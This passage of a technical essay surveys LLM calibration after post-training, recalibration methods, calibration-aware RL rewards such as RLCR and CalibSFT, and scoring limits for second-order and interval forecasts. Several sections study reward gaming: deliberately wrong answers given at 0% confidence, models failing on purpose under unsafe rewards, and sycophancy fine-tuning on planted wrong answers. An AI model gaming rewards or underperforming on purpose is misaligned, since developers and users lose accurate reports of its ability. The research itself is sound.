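| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training added 0.13 to the error and the chat format another 0.03. Accuracy rose for every model.

These models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the table cannot show which one was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues had earlier compared Mistral 7B at three stages: the base model, after SFT, and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the SFT version stayed closer to the base model. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same prediction loss as pretraining. But SFT can also hurt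 calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of poor calibration.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often ten sampled answers to a TruthfulQA question all fell into one group. For Qwen3 14B, the rate was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model. Part of that gap may come from wording, since Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs and base models tend to vary their wording more. In another series of models, the rate was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. For Tulu 3, whose developers used DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, it was 0.5%. The damage therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, and an engineer cannot infer it from the method's name.

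Details of the training algorithm also affect calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance outcomes, using a reward designed for calibration. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, but GRPO produced highly overconfident ones. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. The paper attributes the overconfidence to that division.

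Even rewarding a model for false statements does not always measurably change its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The model gained a point for agreeing, lost a point for contradicting the planted answer, and gained up to half a point for confident wording. Its calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

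The data therefore don't show the "collapse" in Sahoo's title. The starting model, Qwen3 8B, is also not a true base model, since Nakkiran and colleagues list it among the post-trained models. Sahoo then corrected the probabilities with matrix scaling, which uses 200 questions with known answers to fit a table of weights for the log-probabilities of the four options. The error fell to 0.042 for the flattering model, 0.037 for a version fine-tuned on ordinary trivia and 0.060 for the starting model. Sahoo takes the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as a sign of lasting damage from training the model to flatter, but the starting model had the largest error without that training.

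### What recalibration can restore

Matching a model's average confidence to its accuracy may not show which answers are guesses. Suppose a base model answers 200 questions. It knows 100 answers and gives them 100% confidence. It guesses the other 100 with 50% confidence and gets half right. After post-training, it gives the same answers, all with 99% confidence. Since 150 of the 200 are right, an engineer lowers the confidence on every answer to 75%.

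| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.125 | 0.83 |
| After post-training | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| After recalibration | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

The recalibrated model is as well calibrated as the base model, but its confidence scores don't distinguish its guesses from the answers it knows. If post-training had instead left 99.9% on the known answers and 99% on the guesses, the engineer could have mapped those figures back to 100% and 50% without losing any information. The important question is therefore whether post-training preserves the order of the confidence scores. For yes-or-no questions, changing the temperature never alters that order, so it cannot improve the AUROC.

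The evidence on order is mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Plaut and colleagues' finding that chat models' probabilities are badly calibrated but still predict which multiple-choice answers are right. Recalibration should help in that setting. But Leng and colleagues found that ordinary PPO lowered the AUROC of stated confidence and raised its calibration error. Their two remedies raised the AUROC again, which rescaling the scores afterwards could not have done.

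Samples can't rank the questions on which all ten agree. These questions all get the same score, so the AUROC among them is 0.5 whatever the engineer does to the score. Liu found that token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603 on these questions, so some information had survived in the token probabilities. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions whose samples all fell into one group only from 40% to 38%. To see why, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.999 against one alternative. A temperature of 1.5 lowers it to 0.99, and ten samples will still all agree nine times in ten. Kadavath and colleagues applied their repair to probabilities they read directly, where the difference between 0.999 and 0.99 is visible.

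Another repair changes only the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models stated higher confidence when the chat format marked the answer as their own than when it marked the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 18 points when they gave percentages and 27 when they used phrases such as "somewhat high". Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the calibration error by nearly as much, 18 and 26 points. But the researchers asked about all four options of every question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence on all answers would have reduced the error. The result therefore does not show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

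Further training can change a model's output distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with temperature changes using W₁, a distance between distributions where lower is better. For Qwen3 8B, W₁ was between 0.25 and 0.35 at temperatures from 0.5 to 3, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.14 or 0.12, depending on the version.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* addresses errors that a model repeats in every sample. The researchers set the semantic entropy threshold so that 80% of right answers passed. After fine-tuning on varied wordings, the share of wrong answers that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions people had typed into Google. Recalibration alone cannot provide this improvement in error detection.

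Variety may not explain all of that gain. For Llama 3 8B on the same questions, training on varied wordings raised the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.711, but ordinary fine-tuning on single answers raised it to 0.745. On TriviaQA, training on varied wordings also cut the model's accuracy from 69% to 61%, and the new errors may have been easy to detect.

If the developer has published the base model, an engineer can use it as a reference. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses it to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing any parameters, but warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. Even a perfect correction would recover only what the base model's probabilities could express, and a calibrated base model can assign heads a probability of 50% for both the fair coin and the joke-shop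 coin.

To find out which repair she needs, an engineer can run the model from before and after post-training on the same few hundred questions with known answers. If the post-trained model has a higher calibration error but a similar AUROC, fitting a temperature to those questions may be enough. If its AUROC is also lower, she needs a different signal or a differently trained model.

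## Reward honest reports of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration because the usual reward depends only on whether an answer is right. Developers can instead use a reward that also depends on the model's stated confidence. In theory, this rewards honest reports of a single probability, and it works fairly well in practice. But no reward based on one outcome per question can do this for reports of ignorance, such as a second-order distribution or an interval.

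### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but reports q. Under the Brier score, she expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. If p is 0.6, she expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 60%, 0.33 by reporting 90% and 0.40 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if no report does better in expectation than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

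Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the forecaster's penalty were the absolute difference between q and the result instead of the squared difference, her expected penalty would be 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q. She would then do best by reporting 100%, even though she believes the probability is 60%.

A language model can also game the Brier score in a way that a weather forecaster cannot, because it chooses the answer it is rating. If the Brier score is its only reward, it can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

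Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

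If an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, the model does best by reporting 60% confidence, which gives an expected reward of 0.36. Reporting 100% would lower the expected reward to 0.20. With the best report, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The balance between the two parts matters. This table shows the expected reward for an honest report under three schemes.

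| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus the penalty | Correctness minus twice the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

In the last column, a sincere attempt with a 30% chance of success scores lower than a deliberately wrong answer. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln of the probability assigned to the outcome, is also strictly proper. But its penalty has no upper limit, and it outweighs any fixed bonus for correctness when an answer is unlikely enough to be right.

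### What models learn from such rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They created uncertainty by removing one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

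| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

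RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. It was still the best method on the other datasets, but its error of 0.21 there is too large for anyone to treat the stated percentages as accurate. On mathematics, RLCR lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier was equally well calibrated on mathematics and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

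Most of the gain came from the reward. RLCR also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, but removing that analysis raised the error on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model rewarded for correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to fail on purpose. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

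| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced accuracy proportionally most on the hard questions, where a sincere attempt is most likely to have a negative expected reward. Some models trained on unsafe rewards ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. However, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed it on another. The theory therefore identifies unsafe rewards but does not predict whether a model will exploit them in a particular training run.

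Rewards under which an honest report is best in theory can also lead to different errors in practice. Tan and colleagues designed some such rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Models trained with the first kind were generally less overconfident than models trained with the second.

### Why the stated figures bunch together

A reward can only teach a model about confidence values that the model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before reinforcement learning, three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of the answers were wrong. When they trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its stated confidence stayed clustered on a few values.

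The cause is the way reinforcement learning updates a model. The push towards a confidence value is

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times in 100 and 60% once. The push towards 60% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two figures equally often. A model that never states 60% gets no push towards it.

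During training, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model shifting the few confidence values it usually gives to match its average accuracy. In their final tests on eight mathematics datasets, however, the average AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Confidence still responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

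Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, and the targets for all 50 answers average 0.6. The researchers then pick the same number of responses for each target value, so that the model trains on the whole range of confidence. It learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but it learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

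CalibSFT improved all five reward methods it was tested with. On mathematics, calibration error ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 without CalibSFT and from 0.09 to 0.19 with it. On general questions, which the training did not cover, the error ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without it and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. On these questions, using CalibSFT mattered more than the choice of reward.

### Tests that make guessing pay

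Developers also use scores on public tests to choose between models and training methods, so how those tests are marked matters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests favour guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better than "I don't know" however small p is, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1 in 365. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong.

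They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above t, by the same arithmetic as in Manchingal and colleagues' rule for committing to an answer. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper lists the 75% penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

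In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. For the last two columns, the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for errors. Those scores are shown on the penalty scale, where an error loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.

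| Model | Ordinary marking | With the safeguard | Stated credit for abstaining | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they gave credit for abstaining. When the credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, each model scored below zero without the safeguard and so would have done better by never answering.

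The safeguard also raised all four scores when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Stating the rule lets the model adjust to it. GPT-5 without the safeguard scored 0.05 when the prompt omitted the rule and 0.18 when the prompt included it. However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. The experiment shows which methods a test would favour, but not how much models would improve if developers adopted such tests.

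These tests are closely related to RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the threshold test over many thresholds gives a reward that encourages both honesty and effort. RLCR's reward is one example. Suppose a program draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence q is above t. The average reward is then 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)², for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, exactly as in RLCR.

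Both approaches deal only with the chance of being right. A model that has to call a toss of the fair coin or the joke-shop coin should state 50% confidence for each, and should abstain on both if the threshold is 75%.

### Why a single outcome cannot reward a second-order report

To distinguish the coins, the forecaster could report a whole second-order distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any score would reward her for reporting it honestly. Let L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) be the losses that a score assigns to a report R after one toss. If the coin's true probability of heads is θ, the expected loss is θ × L(R, heads) + (1 − θ) × L(R, tails). The forecaster does not know θ, so she averages this over her real beliefs:

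expected loss = m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails),

where m is the average of θ according to those beliefs.

Nothing else about her beliefs appears in the formula. For the fair coin, the coin of unknown bias and the joke-shop coin, m is 1/2, so any given report has the same expected loss whichever coin she holds. If "certainly fair" is the single best report for someone who knows her coin is fair, it is also the single best report for someone holding the joke-shop coin. Therefore no score based on one outcome can be strictly proper for second-order reports.

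A score can still let an honest report tie for best. For example, it can apply the Brier score to the report's average probability, so that every report with the same average gets the same score. Bengs and colleagues state a theorem that rules out even such ties for two classes of loss. This is too strong, because the example belongs to the first class, and they concede that the two classes do not include every loss. The averaging argument covers every loss and is enough to rule out a reward for honesty about ignorance.

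Some existing training methods do worse than allow ties. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined methods that calculate an ordinary score for each value of θ in the report and average the results. With the Brier score, this average equals

(average of θ − result)² + variance of θ,

so the learner pays for every bit of doubt it reports. A forecaster with the joke-shop coin loses 0.50 if she honestly reports that θ is 0 or 1. She loses 0.33 if she reports that every value is equally likely, and only 0.25 if she claims to be certain that the coin is fair. A learner trained this way will claim certainty about θ after three tosses as readily as after three thousand.

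Developers often counter this with a second penalty that pulls the report towards a uniform distribution. The reported uncertainty then depends partly on the weight they choose for that penalty. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian, starting from a prior that does not come from the data.

### Intervals meet the same obstacle

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a parallel result in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012). No score that gives a single number can be strictly proper for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability.

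Suppose the Brier score applies to precise reports, so that reporting 50% for one coin toss receives a penalty of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. The Brier score doesn't define a penalty for the report "0 to 1", so someone has to choose one.

- If it costs 0.30 either way, a person who knows nothing about the coin does better by reporting 50%.
- If it costs 0.20 either way, a person who knows that the coin is fair does better by reporting "0 to 1".
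- If it costs 0.25 either way, both people are indifferent between the two reports.

Giving the interval different penalties for heads and tails does not help. Let its penalty be a after heads and b after tails. If √a + √b is at least 1, some precise report has a penalty no larger than the interval's, whichever way the coin lands. If the sum is below 1, the interval has a smaller penalty than some precise report whichever way the coin lands, so a person who holds that precise probability has a reason to lie by reporting the interval.

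In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017), Miriam Schoenfield concludes from arguments of this kind that if accuracy is all that matters in belief, evidence can never require anyone to hold imprecise probabilities. Defenders of credal sets can answer that beliefs should also reflect the weight of the evidence, but then they need a standard other than accuracy.

Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler respond differently in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016). They drop the requirement that a rational person expect her own beliefs to be more accurate than any alternative, and require only that she not expect an alternative to be more accurate. This permits the tie in the third case. Their standard is reasonable for judging whether beliefs are rational, but when an honest report only ties with another, training does not favor the honest one.

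For forecasters who follow certain decision rules, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found a way to break the ties by comparing forecasts on several numbers in order of priority. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single number, so it cannot use such a score directly.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Singh, Chau and Muandet let the user of a forecast tell the forecaster how she combines a set of probabilities into one, for instance by averaging them or taking the worst case. Choosing among such rules at random then makes honest reports optimal. This assumes that the forecaster evaluates her own prospects by the announced rule, but a model in training moves towards whatever scored better on average. If a program applied the Brier score to the lower probability on some questions and to the upper one on others, both would move towards the observed frequency, and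 the interval would shrink to a point.

### Ways around the limit

The limit does little harm if every question has one right answer. Damani and colleagues note that a model's answer to such a question is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 60% reflects the limits of the model's information or computation. On these questions, RLCR therefore rewards an honest report of missing knowledge without a second number. But someone has to know which questions have one right answer, because a reader who sees 60% on an unsorted question cannot tell whether it reflects missing knowledge.

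Another way is to score two independent outcomes together. Suppose the forecaster must give the probability that two tosses of the same coin will match, and we score her answer with the Brier penalty. The table shows her expected loss.

| Coin | Honest report | Loss if honest | Loss if she reports 50% | Loss if she reports 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
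| Unknown bias | 67% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Joke-shop coin | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

For each coin, only an honest report now minimizes the expected loss. The earlier proof does not apply, because the expected loss depends on the average of θ² as well as the average of θ. But the two tosses must be scored jointly. If a program scores them separately and adds the losses, the expected loss again depends only on the average of θ, no matter how many tosses there are.

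Pair training uses differences in the true probability among questions that a model treats alike. Bengs and colleagues say that the data needed to learn a second-order distribution cannot exist even in principle, because the true probability for a given question is fixed. That is right for one question, but the true probability can still vary across a group of questions.

Training on pairs requires a second independent answer to every question, which web text seldom provides. Pairs also reward honesty only about the mean and variance of θ, so rewarding honesty about the rest of its distribution requires three or more answers per question.

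A developer can also score how the model acts on its uncertainty. The task has to let the model learn something before it answers, because the choice between answering and abstaining on a single outcome depends only on the chance of being right. Suppose a model earns 1 point for calling a coin toss correctly and can give up 0.1 points to see a practice toss of the same coin first.

| Coin | Expected score if it calls at once | Expected score if it pays for a practice toss |
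|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Unknown bias | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Joke-shop coin | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The model should give up some of its score to see a practice toss only if it has something to learn from it. This works for the same reason as the pairs, because the score depends on how much the practice toss helps predict the next one. For a chatbot, the practice toss could be a web search or a question to the user. The developer has to build a training environment with real sources of information and set a score penalty for using them, but does not need two answers to each question.

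This rewards knowing when a particular source will help. If a search engine has nothing on an obscure person's birthday, the model should not take the penalty for searching even if it does not know the date, so its decision not to search does not show that it knows. Training can also stall, as Wang and colleagues describe. A model that almost never searches is seldom rewarded for searching, so it may go on guessing even when a search would be worth the penalty.
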